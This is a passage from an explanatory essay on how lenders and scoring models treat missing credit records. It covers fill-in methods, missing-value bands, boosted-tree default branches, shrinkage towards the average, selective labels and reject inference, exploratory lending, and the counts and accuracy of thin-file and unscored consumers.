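Zero fill gives the trader the same score as someone who had a loan for five years and never paid on time. Zero fill can happen by accident because of how computers store large tables. If most cells are zero, a "sparse" format saves memory by storing only the nonzero ones, much as Reiter's airline database stored only the flights that exist. A program that reads the table later has to treat the unstored cells as either zero or missing.

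Popular programs treat unstored cells differently. LightGBM, a free modelling program, treats them as zeros by default, according to *Advanced Topics* in its manual. In XGBoost, a similar program, models built from decision trees treat them as missing, while linear models treat them as zeros, according to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Converting the table to an ordinary format may also fill the gaps with zeros. A lender could therefore change the trader's score by switching programs or file formats, without changing its formula. If a program treats every unstored cell as missing, people with a true zero are treated the same way as the trader.

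With average fill, the trader's penalty is smaller, at 30 points, and the trader passes. But someone who paid on time in only 10 of the 60 months, none of them on record, also passes. That person would score 520 and fail with full records, but scores 590 with average fill. Because everyone with a blank receives the same number, the method lowers the scores of the most reliable people without records and raises those of the least reliable.

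Average fill also assumes that people without records pay on time as often as people with them. If they average 30 months, their scores should average 560, but the lender is accepting all of them at 590. Average fill is still a common setting. *Missing Values*, a manual page for the H2O modelling software, describes it as the default for the software's linear models.

A lender can make a better guess by using the applicant's other inputs. One method in *Credit Scorecard Modeling with Missing Values*, a worked example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, fills the gap using values from the most similar applicants. The trader would then receive a number based on other traders instead of mostly on clerks. That improves the guess if the values are missing at random, though it could still be far off if the traders who have records are unusual. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) cites earlier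 research showing that no single method of filling blanks works best for every cause of missing values.

Some blanks have no true value to estimate. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a health survey in which people who received no care for an illness or injury should skip the question about how often they got that care as soon as they wanted. Similarly, a scorecard's count of on-time months doesn't apply to someone who has never had a debt, and filling in 45 would credit them with payments they never had to make.

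### Letting past borrowers set the value

In a real model, training would set the indicator's 40-point deduction from the repayments of past borrowers who had the same blank, though it may look like a fine for having no records. Feng and colleagues point out that in a linear model, adding an indicator amounts to choosing a fill-in value at the same time as the other weights. On the invented scorecard, a blank is worth 90 − 40 = 50 points. Each recorded month is worth 2 points, so the trader gets the same points as someone with 25 on-time months.

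Training would arrive at 25 if past borrowers with blanks had repaid about as well as borrowers with 25 recorded months. The result would be the same whether the lender had first filled the blanks with 0 or 45, because the indicator's weight would make up the difference. If the lender had used 0, the weight would be +50 and the trader would again score 550.

Feng and colleagues give a strong argument for keeping this information. They proved that filling in blanks and then discarding the record of which ones were blank can reduce the accuracy of the best model that meets a fairness limit. In the worst cases the loss approaches 33 percentage points, whatever the filling method and however much data the analyst has. The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. In their experiments, adding indicators also consistently gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness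 than filling alone. Their fairness measures compare groups, such as people of different races, so a model can do well on them and still leave the trader 70 points short.

Points scorecards often achieve the same thing with a "missing" band. An analyst divides each input into bands, such as age ranges, and gives each band points according to how past borrowers in it repaid. MathWorks' example has 1,200 past borrowers, 803 good and 397 bad. Thirty of them have no recorded age, 19 good and 11 bad. The analyst compares the band's share of all good borrowers with its share of all bad ones and takes the logarithm, a figure that credit analysts call the weight of evidence:

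ln((19 ÷ 803) ÷ (11 ÷ 397)) = −0.158

The minus sign means that the band is slightly worse than average. The software then converts this figure to points.

| Input | Worst band shown | Best band shown | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 33: 54 points | 58 or over: 97 points | 65 points |
| Home | Tenant: 62 points | Other: 91 points | 74 points |
| Income | Under 29,000: 29 points | 47,000 or over: 97 points | No score, or 29 points if the analyst chooses the minimum |

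A blank for age lowers a 60-year-old's score by 32 points and raises a 25-year-old's by 11. An applicant who rents would gain 12 points by leaving the housing question blank.

The points for a small band are also unreliable. If two of the 11 bad borrowers without a recorded age had repaid, the band's weight of evidence would have been +0.135. Assuming the model gave age the same overall weight, every later applicant with no recorded age would have received about 77 points instead of 65.

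Nobody in the training data had a blank for income, and by default the software gives no score to an applicant whose income is missing. If the analyst selects the option for minimum points, a person who earns 50,000 but cannot prove it receives 29 points, the same as someone known to earn under 29,000. That is 68 points fewer than the person would receive with proof, and there is no evidence about how people with missing incomes repay to justify the difference.

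Boosted trees handle blanks differently. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds together many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by earlier trees. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) gives every question a default branch for people whose answer is missing. During training, the program tries sending all of them down each branch and keeps the choice that fits past outcomes better.

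Suppose a tree asks whether someone has at least 30 on-time months, and the past borrowers are as follows.

| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months or more | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Under 30 months | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Missing | 200 | 22 | 11% |

In its simplest form, Chen and Guestrin's measure of fit squares the number of defaults in each branch, divides by the number of people there, and adds the two results:

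- Blanks with the reliable group: 46² ÷ 800 + 40² ÷ 200 = 10.65
- Blanks with the risky group: 24² ÷ 600 + 62² ÷ 400 = 10.57

The program sends blanks to the reliable branch, where the predicted risk is 46 ÷ 800, or 5.75 percent. If 24 of the 200 people with blanks had defaulted instead of 22, the totals would have been 10.88 for the reliable branch and 11.20 for the risky one, so the program would have sent blanks to the risky branch, where the predicted risk would have been 64 ÷ 400, or 16 percent. Two more defaults would have nearly tripled the trader's estimated risk in this tree, although the default rate of people with blanks would have risen only from 11 to 12 percent. Later trees can correct part of the error, so the jump in a finished model should be smaller.

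When the training data had no blanks for a question, the H2O software and scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, send people with blanks down whichever branch had more training examples. Here that would put the trader with the reliable group. At a lender whose past borrowers mostly had short histories, the same rule would put the trader with the risky group, again without any evidence about people with blanks.

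### Weak records and the pull towards the average

Most people with gaps in their records have some records. Suppose the trader opened a mobile money account a year ago and the lender can see twelve months of payments. They are an imperfect guide, since one slow season or a few payments through a relative's phone could distort them. The lender sees a signal made up of two parts:

signal = true quality + noise

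Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked through this model for employers who see a test score and want to know a worker's skill. They were building on *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, a 1972 paper by the economist Edmund Phelps. The best estimate lies between the average for the group and the person's own signal:

estimate = (1 − r) × average + r × signal

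r = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The number r is the slope of the straight line that predicts quality from the signal with the smallest average squared error. That slope is the covariance of quality and signal divided by the variance of the signal. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). Noise is unrelated to quality, so the covariance equals the variance of quality. The variance of the signal is the variance of quality plus the variance of noise, so r is the variance of quality divided by that sum. The line must also predict average quality for someone with an average signal, so the average gets a weight of 1 − r.

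Suppose two applicants have equally good-looking records, each with a signal of 660. Average quality is 600 with a spread of 50, and the cut-off is 630.

| | Long record | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the noise | 25 | 55 |
| r | 2,500 ÷ 3,125 = 0.80 | 2,500 ÷ 5,525 = 0.45 |
| Estimate | 648 | 627 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

These two levels of noise are roughly what sixty and twelve months of records would give if each month's noise had a spread of 190 and the months varied independently. The clerk with five years of records passes, while the trader with one equally good year fails. This pull of a weakly supported estimate towards the average is called shrinkage. With no records, r falls to zero and everyone receives the average, as with average fill.

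The lender's estimate is not a mistake in the usual sense. Among all applicants with short records and a signal of 660, true quality really does average 627. A lender that took their signals at face value would overestimate them by 33 points on average and would probably lose money on some of the loans. But an applicant whose true quality is 660 bears the cost of that caution. Aigner and Cain also worked out the average estimate for people of a given true quality, and from it follows the average missing-record penalty:

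average penalty = (1 − r) × (true quality − average)

For someone whose true quality is 660, the penalty averages 12 points with a long record and 33 with a short one. If quality and noise follow bell curves, as Aigner and Cain assume, this person has an 82 percent chance of passing with a long record and 45 percent with a short one. The economists Blattner and Nelson have since measured this kind of noise in American credit data.

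A lender also has to choose which average to use. If it replaces 600 with 580, the average for traders, the trader's estimate falls from 627 to 616. A stronger record would make this choice matter less, because the average would carry less weight.

Boosted trees produce a similar pull when the training data includes few people like the applicant. Chen and Guestrin's method adds a constant to the number of people in a branch before calculating the branch's adjustment, so that the adjustment doesn't depend too much on a few cases. If the constant is 1 and two traders each did 50 points better than predicted, the branch adds 100 ÷ 3, or about 33 points, to their scores. With a thousand such traders, it would add almost 50.

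### Whom the pull helps

The penalty is negative for anyone below the average. An applicant with a signal of 540 gets an estimate of 552 with a long record and 573 with a short one. At a cut-off of 560, the applicant gets a loan only with the short record. Weak evidence moves estimates toward the average, which helps poor payers and hurts good ones.

The effect on a whole group depends on the cut-off. Suppose two groups have the same average quality of 600 and the same spread of 50, but one has long records and the other has short ones. Shrinkage bunches the short-record group's estimates more tightly around 600, so fewer are very high or very low. The next table shows the share of each group that passes, again assuming bell curves.

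| Cut-off | Long records | Short records |
|---|---|---|
| 630 | 25% | 19% |
| 570 | 75% | 81% |

A strict lender accepts a smaller share of people with short records than of people with long ones, and a lenient lender accepts a larger share, although the two groups are equally reliable. Even the lenient lender underestimates the best payers with short records, so it may charge them more interest or lend them less. An auditor who looked only at that lender's acceptance rates might miss this harm.

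Phelps had noticed a reversal of this kind. According to Aigner and Cain, Phelps mostly assumed that ability varied more among black workers than among white workers, which makes the same test a more reliable guide to black workers' skill. Employers would then expect more of a black applicant than of a white applicant if both had the same high score, and less if both had the same low score. Aigner and Cain found the assumption unappealing because the SAT, an American university entrance test, had predicted black students' later grades less reliably than white students' grades.

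They also objected to calling the result discrimination between groups. If two groups are equally skilled on average and employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, both groups earn the same on average, because underpayment of the best workers offsets overpayment of the weakest. They concluded that statistical theories of this sort were unlikely to explain much discrimination in labour markets. Their argument is sound for wages that change smoothly with the estimate, but it doesn't apply to a lender with a cut-off. A good payer who loses 33 points can be refused a loan, and giving those points to a weak payer may not be enough to get that person approved.

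### When the model predicts income

Welfare agencies use the same mathematics when they estimate income from visible traits, such as roof material or the number of rooms. The usual measure of how well such a formula works is R-squared, the share of the variation in income that the traits account for. An R-squared of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the formula predicts the average for everyone.

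R-squared plays the part of r. A formula fitted by the standard method, least squares, leaves errors that are unrelated to its predictions. The covariance of predicted and true income is therefore equal to the variance of the predictions. Divide that by the variance of true income and the result is R-squared, which is also the slope of the line that gives the average prediction for each level of true income:

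average prediction = average income + R-squared × (true income − average income)

Suppose average income is 20,000 shillings a month and R-squared is 0.46. Households with 15,000 are 5,000 below the average, but the formula places them only 0.46 × 5,000 = 2,300 below it, at 17,700. They look 2,700 shillings richer than they are, and households with 25,000 look 2,700 poorer. These figures assume that a straight line describes the relationship well. Incomes are usually skewed, so the error for the very poorest could be somewhat larger or smaller.

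The pull towards the average hurts the best payers in credit scoring and the poorest households in welfare, where a low figure qualifies a household for help. If the programme's limit is 16,000 shillings, a household with 15,000 should qualify, but the typical prediction for such a household is 1,700 too high. True income would have to be as low as about 11,300 before the average prediction fell to the limit. The same arithmetic applies to Kenya's health-insurance formula.

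An agency can avoid part of the problem by ranking households and helping, say, the 20% with the lowest predictions. Pulling every prediction towards the average by the same proportion does not change their order, so the limit no longer excludes people just because the predictions are bunched together. The order will still contain many errors at an R-squared of 0.46. A family that earns almost nothing but lives in an inherited brick house can rank as richer than a family with a steady wage and one rented room.

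## Why refused applicants never correct the model

The value of a missing indicator depends on how past borrowers with the same blank repaid, and a lender has repayment records only for people it accepted. If it refuses the market trader, it never finds out whether the trader would have repaid, so nothing in its data shows that the refusal was a mistake. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the known outcome of a past case, and here labels exist only for people who were accepted earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with bail, where a court that keeps a defendant in jail cannot observe whether that person would have returned for trial. Similarly, an employer never sees the work of someone it didn't hire.

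Applications with no repayment outcome can make up most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, or 86 percent, have no repayment outcome.

### Three rounds of lending

The lender in the earlier example earns $12 on a repaid $100 loan and loses $100 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 12 ÷ 112, or 10.7 percent. Suppose the true default rate among cash workers without a file is 6 percent. The lender has lent to only 20 of them, and 3 defaulted. About one lender in nine would see at least that many defaults by chance. A second lender also started with 20 such borrowers, but none defaulted. Each lender then receives 100 new applications from cash workers every round.

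| | Unlucky lender | Estimated risk | Lucky lender | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 defaults in 20 loans | 15% | 0 defaults in 20 loans | 0% |
| Round 1 | Refuses all 100 | 15% | Accepts 100, 6 default | 6 ÷ 120 = 5.0% |
| Round 2 | Refuses all 100 | 15% | Accepts 100, 6 default | 12 ÷ 220 = 5.5% |
| Round 3 | Refuses all 100 | 15% | Accepts 100, 6 default | 18 ÷ 320 = 5.6% |

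Both lenders started with a wrong estimate, but only the lucky one made the loans that corrected it. The unlucky lender has refused 300 people, 282 of whom would have repaid. Retraining its model after every round doesn't change the result, because it gets no new data on people without files. A trader it refused in round 1 also has no new loan for a bureau to record, so the trader applies in round 3 with the same empty file.

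Overly pessimistic estimates can last indefinitely, while overly optimistic ones tend to get corrected. Across many lenders, this shifts the average error against people without records, even if every lender started with an unbiased sample.

Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem because, like the model's training, they use accepted borrowers. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 rounds. When they tested the model on accepted borrowers, only about 1.4 percent of the people it would approve appeared to be bad risks. On a representative sample of all applicants, the figure was 21 percent.

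### What the accepted borrowers can reveal

*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) shows which facts about all applicants a lender can recover from data on the accepted ones. It represents each way of making decisions as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the simplest graph, an applicant's recorded features affect both the decision and repayment, and the decision determines whether the applicant appears in the data.

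An automated rule that uses only those features leaves repayment outcomes missing at random, so the lender can recover the risk for people with given features:

P(default | features, accepted) = P(default | features)

The lender cannot infer the mix of features among all applicants from its borrowers, because it used those features to decide who got a loan. If 80 of its 1,000 borrowers work for cash, cash workers could have been a tenth of the applicants or more than half.

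| How the lender decided | Risk for given features | Mix of features among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm used recorded features only | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| An officer also used an unrecorded fact that affects repayment only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| An officer also used an unrecorded fact that affects repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

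A loan officer might visit the market and accept the traders with busy stalls. If nobody records how busy the stalls were, the accepted traders will repay better than refused traders who look the same on file would have. Giving the officer an algorithm's recommendation doesn't remove this problem. The features must also include any protected trait that affects repayment directly, or a simple estimate from accepted borrowers will be wrong.

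Leaving out refused applicants also makes fairness checks less reliable. Goel and colleagues took the Adult census data and deleted from the training set the people whom a model rated least likely to have a high income. They then trained a model on the remaining data, using a method meant to give two groups equal false positive rates. The gap between those rates was 0.7 percentage points in the remaining training data but 7.3 points in complete test data.

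The result for automated decisions requires the lender to have accepted some borrowers with each combination of features. If a rule refuses everyone without a file, the lender has no repayment records for people like the trader, and any estimate for the trader is an extrapolation from people who have files. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when no relevant fact is hidden.

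Goel and colleagues also assume that the decision doesn't change whether a person would repay. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, using a 14-day cut-off that affects how many credit inquiries count against a person. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It also raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier bad marks, but did not change it among people with clean records. The assumption therefore looks safer for people with clean records than for those with past trouble, though the comparison provides little evidence about people who have no score to lower.

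### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to repair their data with reject inference, which means guessing outcomes for refused applicants and adding those applicants to the training data. The guesses usually come from the model that refused them. Three versions of reject inference would treat the unlucky lender's 300 refusals as follows.

| Method | Guessed defaults among the 300 | New estimate of risk |
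|---|---|---|
| Apply the current 15% estimate | 45 | 48 ÷ 320 = 15% |
| Assume refused people are twice as risky | 90 | 93 ÷ 320 = 29% |
| Label everyone refused as a defaulter | 300 | 303 ÷ 320 = 95% |
| (What would have happened) | 18 | 21 ÷ 320 = 7% |

In the top row, the estimate is unchanged, but it now appears to rest on 320 cases instead of 20. The next row shows a crude form of parcelling, in which an analyst groups refused applicants by score and chooses a default rate for each group. This works if the analyst chooses accurate rates, but that requires already knowing roughly what the lender is trying to find out.

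Kozodoi and colleagues could test such methods properly because Monedo, a small-loan company in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally refuse. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those accepted in the usual way. Refused applicants were therefore riskier on average, as Monedo's model had predicted. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the random sample came from the same population, 73 to 84 percent of the people Monedo refused would have fallen that far behind, and the rest would have been good customers.

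The researchers trained models using different ways of handling the refused applicants and tested them on the random sample. The next table shows the share of bad loans each model would have approved, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 25.1% |
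| Label by whether the old model's score passes a cut-off | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did much worse than ignoring them, and the three other common methods in the table also did slightly worse on this measure. Kozodoi and colleagues' method did better by being selective. It sets aside the refused applicants who look least or most like accepted borrowers, and labels only people for whom a simple model gives a confident prediction. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) also labels the refused applicants who most resemble a known group. This caution probably improves the model for many people but leaves out the trader, whose blanks look unlike anything in an accepted borrower's file.

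Specialists disagree about whether reject inference brings real gains. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some attribute any benefit to chance and others expect moderate improvements. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic objection, using a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and saw 169 defaults. It argues that the bank's data do not determine the error that reject inference is supposed to correct. The traders' missing takings presented the same difficulty, since two different populations produced the same file. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, these methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases a model is meant to find that it does find.

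### Other lenders and more lenient examiners

A lender can sometimes learn from a credit bureau whether someone it refused later repaid another bank's loan. The clerk can probably borrow from a competitor and so leave such a record, but the trader won't leave one if the only other lender is a savings club that reports to nobody. People who found another loan may also differ from those who didn't.

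Differences between loan officers offer another source of evidence about refused applicants. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 100 applicants to each of two officers. The strict officer accepts 40, of whom 2 default, and the lenient officer accepts 60, of whom 3 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 borrowers account for one extra default, a rate of 5 percent. That is well under the break-even rate, so the strict officer is turning away profitable customers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) generalizes this idea. Branches or regions with different cut-offs could be compared in the same way if their applicants were otherwise similar.

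In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) tested for bias at a high-cost British lender by comparing the profit from borrowers who only just got a loan. If examiners are unbiased, these borrowers should be equally profitable whatever group they belong to. Immigrants and older people among them brought in more long-run profit, which suggests that examiners had held them to a higher standard. The firm judged its examiners by a short-run measure, which showed no such bias.

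These methods only reveal the outcomes of people whom somebody accepted. If every officer follows the same score and the score rules out anyone without a file, there is no lenient officer whose decisions could show how those applicants would have done.

### Accepting people in order to learn

The direct remedy is exploration, or deliberately accepting some uncertain applicants to see how they turn out. The unlucky lender could accept 100 cash workers. It would expect to earn $528 if their true default rate is 6 percent and to lose $480 if it is 15 percent. If 6 of them defaulted, its estimate of the default rate would fall to 9 ÷ 120, or 7.5 percent, and it would keep lending. Over three such rounds, it would expect to gain $1,584 at the lower rate and lose $480 at the higher one, because it could stop after a bad first round. Ignoring the chance of a misleading first result, the experiment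 is worth running if the lender thinks the lower rate is at least 23 percent likely.

A lender can limit the cost by choosing whom to test. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes admitting people only within a certain distance below the cut-off, since mistakes cost more further down. But a large penalty for a missing record can put reliable people below that range.

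Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a method that looks for uncertainty instead. They had 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent on the résumé alone, and only a tenth of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict who would be hired if interviewed. One version chose applicants by that prediction. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

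score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The bonus is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. Unlike shrinkage, this rule raises a promising applicant's score when the evidence is weak. The table compares the people each approach would have interviewed in 2018 and early 2019.

| Who chooses | Hired if interviewed | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
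| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Prediction only | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Prediction plus bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Exploration more than doubled both the hiring rate and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees compared with the recruiters' choices. Its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than that of prediction alone. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from the model with the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure.

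The study has a selective-labels problem of its own, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in interviews. Li and colleagues estimated this from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, but the estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could test for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The strict recruiters chose no better applicants than the lenient ones did, so recruiters probably weren't spotting such weaknesses.

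The results are strong evidence that this company overlooked good applicants, but weaker evidence that exploration helps a model learn much. Neither version visibly learned during the 16 months, but in simulations the version with the bonus detected sooner that one group's quality had improved. The outcome measured was also the company's own decision to hire, because only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. An applicant with a gap in their work record would gain from the bonus only if such gaps were rare among people the company had already interviewed.

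### Who pays for the lesson

Several lenders have experimented with their approval decisions. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that approved borderline applicants with a preset probability, for three-month loans at 60 percent annual interest. In a Nigerian trial described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users*, a lender approved some applicants regardless of their score.

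The lender pays first when such loans fail, and may pass the cost on to other customers through higher interest. It may also lose the benefit when they succeed. If it reports a trader's good repayment to the bureau, a competitor can offer that trader a cheaper loan without having paid for any of the failures. A lender acting alone will therefore probably make fewer of these loans than would be good for applicants as a whole.

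The test can also harm borrowers. At Monedo, 66 percent of the random sample, or about 1,300 people, fell seriously behind. A default also replaces a blank with a bad record. On the first invented scorecard, it would lower the trader's score from 420 to 330, so a lender with a cut-off of 400 would have accepted the trader before the test but would refuse them afterwards. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that lower scores then make further defaults more likely for people who already have bad marks.

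However, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024) studied a Kenyan lender that randomly approved applicants it would otherwise have refused, and found that access to credit improved borrowers' finances on average. The people who defaulted may still have been worse off. The Nigerian team is trying to address this with credit scores that predict who will benefit from a loan.

Smaller test loans would reduce the harm. The lowest initial offer in the Nigerian trial was about $2.75. In Kenya, a lender could keep the amount due below 1,000 shillings so that a default would not reach the credit bureaus. But someone who repays $3 on time may not be able to repay $100, so the lender would have to raise the amount in steps and accept more risk at each step.

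## Credit scoring of people with thin files or none

A lender that asks a credit bureau for the market trader's score may not get one. Singhal and ElShazly (2026) break down a typical FICO score in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. Payment history counts for about 35 percent of the score, amounts owed for 30 percent, length of credit history for 15 percent, and new applications and the mix of credit types for 10 percent each. All five depend on formal financial records. None of the trader's lenders reports to a bureau, so the bureau has no records from which to calculate a score.

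### What a model needs before it returns a score

Each company that sells credit scores decides how much data a file must hold to be scored, and none discloses its exact rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, divides the files that fall short into two types. A stale file has no recently reported activity, such as that of someone who paid off a mortgage years ago and has used only a debit card since. An insufficient file has too few accounts with enough payment history, such as that of a student who got a first credit card last month. The CFPB calls these files "unscored" instead of "unscorable" because a model with looser requirements might score them.

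Lenders' own models also require a minimum amount of history. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes a model for the Danish lender Nykredit that covers only borrowers with at least 12 months of loan history, so the bank needs separate models for everyone else. *CADENCE* (2026) forecasts payments in business bank accounts for the lender Slope. A customer needs at least 180 days of history, and the model forecasts a series of payments only if the series already contains three payments. A farmer who sells a crop twice a year would need a full year of records to reach three sales.

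A lender that gets no score can refuse the applicant, ask an employee to read bank statements, demand collateral, use a second model built for short histories, or start with a low credit limit. At Vexi, a Mexican credit card company that Singhal and ElShazly profile, about 65 percent of customers are first-time borrowers and credit limits typically start as low as $50. The lender's choice determines how large the penalty for missing records is. A trader who needs $500 for stock gets no loan if the lender refuses, and a $50 limit is not much better.

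### Counting Americans without a score

In 2015 the CFPB published a widely cited estimate that 25.9 million American adults, or 11.0 percent, were credit invisible in December 2010, meaning they had no credit record. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, June 2025) corrected that figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, and added an estimate for 2020.

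| Percent of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Unscored, stale file | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Unscored, insufficient file | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| No record | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The first estimate was wrong because the researchers used a sample of credit files that, unknown to them, left out every file holding only closed accounts, deferred student loans or debts in collection (unpaid bills passed to a debt collector). The CFPB had estimated the number of people with no credit record by subtracting the number of files from the number of adults in the census, so it counted each omitted file as a person with no record.

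Kambara and Luce also made a change that had the opposite effect. Unlike the first estimate, theirs does not count a file as a credit record if it holds only inquiries, the entries that appear when a lender checks an applicant. An inquiry shows that someone applied for credit but not that they ever used any. On its own, this change would have raised the invisible share from 11 to 12 percent.

Most of the people the correction moved out of the invisible group still had no score. A file with only a closed account or a debt in collection rarely has enough payment history for a model to use. It can show one unpaid bill and none of the hundreds the person paid. The unscored share for 2010 rose from 8.3 to 12.7 percent, while the share of adults without a score for any reason fell only slightly, from 19.3 to 18.4 percent.

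In 2020 about 7.0 million American adults had no credit record, and about 25 million more (9.8 percent of adults) had a record that the model could not score. A programme that only created records for people who had none would therefore miss most of the adults without scores.

The count of invisible people is sensitive to duplicate files, which arise when a bureau has not matched part of a person's history to their main file. Kambara and Luce treated files that vanished within four years as probable fragments and discarded them. If 1 percent of the remaining 2020 files were still duplicates, the true number of invisible adults would be about 9.5 million instead of 7.0 million. The unscored share depends on the one commercial model the CFPB used, which the CFPB believes defines a usable file relatively narrowly. The CFPB has not yet broken down the corrected figures by income, race or place.

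### Scores that predict worse for some groups

A credit file can contain enough information to produce a score but too little to produce a good one. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem using the credit files of 50 million American consumers from 2009 to 2017. They linked the files to marketing data, property deeds and information about mortgage lenders. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and grouped all minorities together. They used a credit bureau's estimate of income and defined "low income" as the bottom quarter of their sample.

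Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0 on mortgage applicants. A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Over 90 percent of applicants had at least one other loan. Among people who got a mortgage, default on these loans was closely related to default on the mortgage.

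The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

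The model itself may cause the gap. It may have learned mostly from white and better-off borrowers, or it may need race as an input, which American law forbids. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They then trained a separate model for each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap meaningfully, with either a simple formula or boosted trees. A lender is therefore unlikely to close the gap by running a better algorithm on the same files.

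The contents of the files mattered much more.

| What the file contains | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–2 accounts | 0.72 |
| 10–14 accounts | 0.85 |
| A past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |
| No past default | 0.82 |

When a person who repaid is compared with one who defaulted, the credit score ranks them in the wrong order 28 percent of the time if their files have one or two accounts, and 15 percent of the time if they have 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have one or two accounts. Minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have a severe default on file.

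Differences in file contents explained between 46 and 53 percent of the gaps in accuracy. That share can't all be attributed to missing records, because the calculation combined the thickness of the file with the type of accounts and the history of default. A recorded default makes later behaviour harder to predict, but it is not a missing record. Missing records could also explain some of the remaining gap, which was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report first defaults less consistently for some groups. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make default harder to predict even from a complete file.

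To estimate what the inaccuracy costs, they built a model of a mortgage lender that combines the credit score with other information, such as the loan's size relative to the house's value. They also needed to know how borrowers who only just got a loan had repaid, so they used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, in which regulators periodically check how much banks lend in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the extra loans go to borderline applicants.

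The noise in minority applicants' scores had an estimated spread 2.2 times as large as the noise in other applicants' scores. The earlier shrinkage example happens to use the same ratio, 55 points to 25, which was enough to turn an acceptance into a refusal. In the mortgage data, lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and over 50 percent of others. The model predicts that if minority applicants' scores had been as precise as everyone else's, their approval rate would have risen by 8 percentage points, about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would have come from lenders refusing fewer people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted.

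Equally precise scores would have raised the approval rate for low-income applicants by only 0.8 percentage points, because they would have helped some good borrowers but also identified risky ones whom lenders were approving by mistake.

Borderline minority borrowers defaulted at a rate of 6.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for other borderline borrowers, so there was little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. Noise in credit scores can still lead to a group being denied loans even if every lender applies the same standard.

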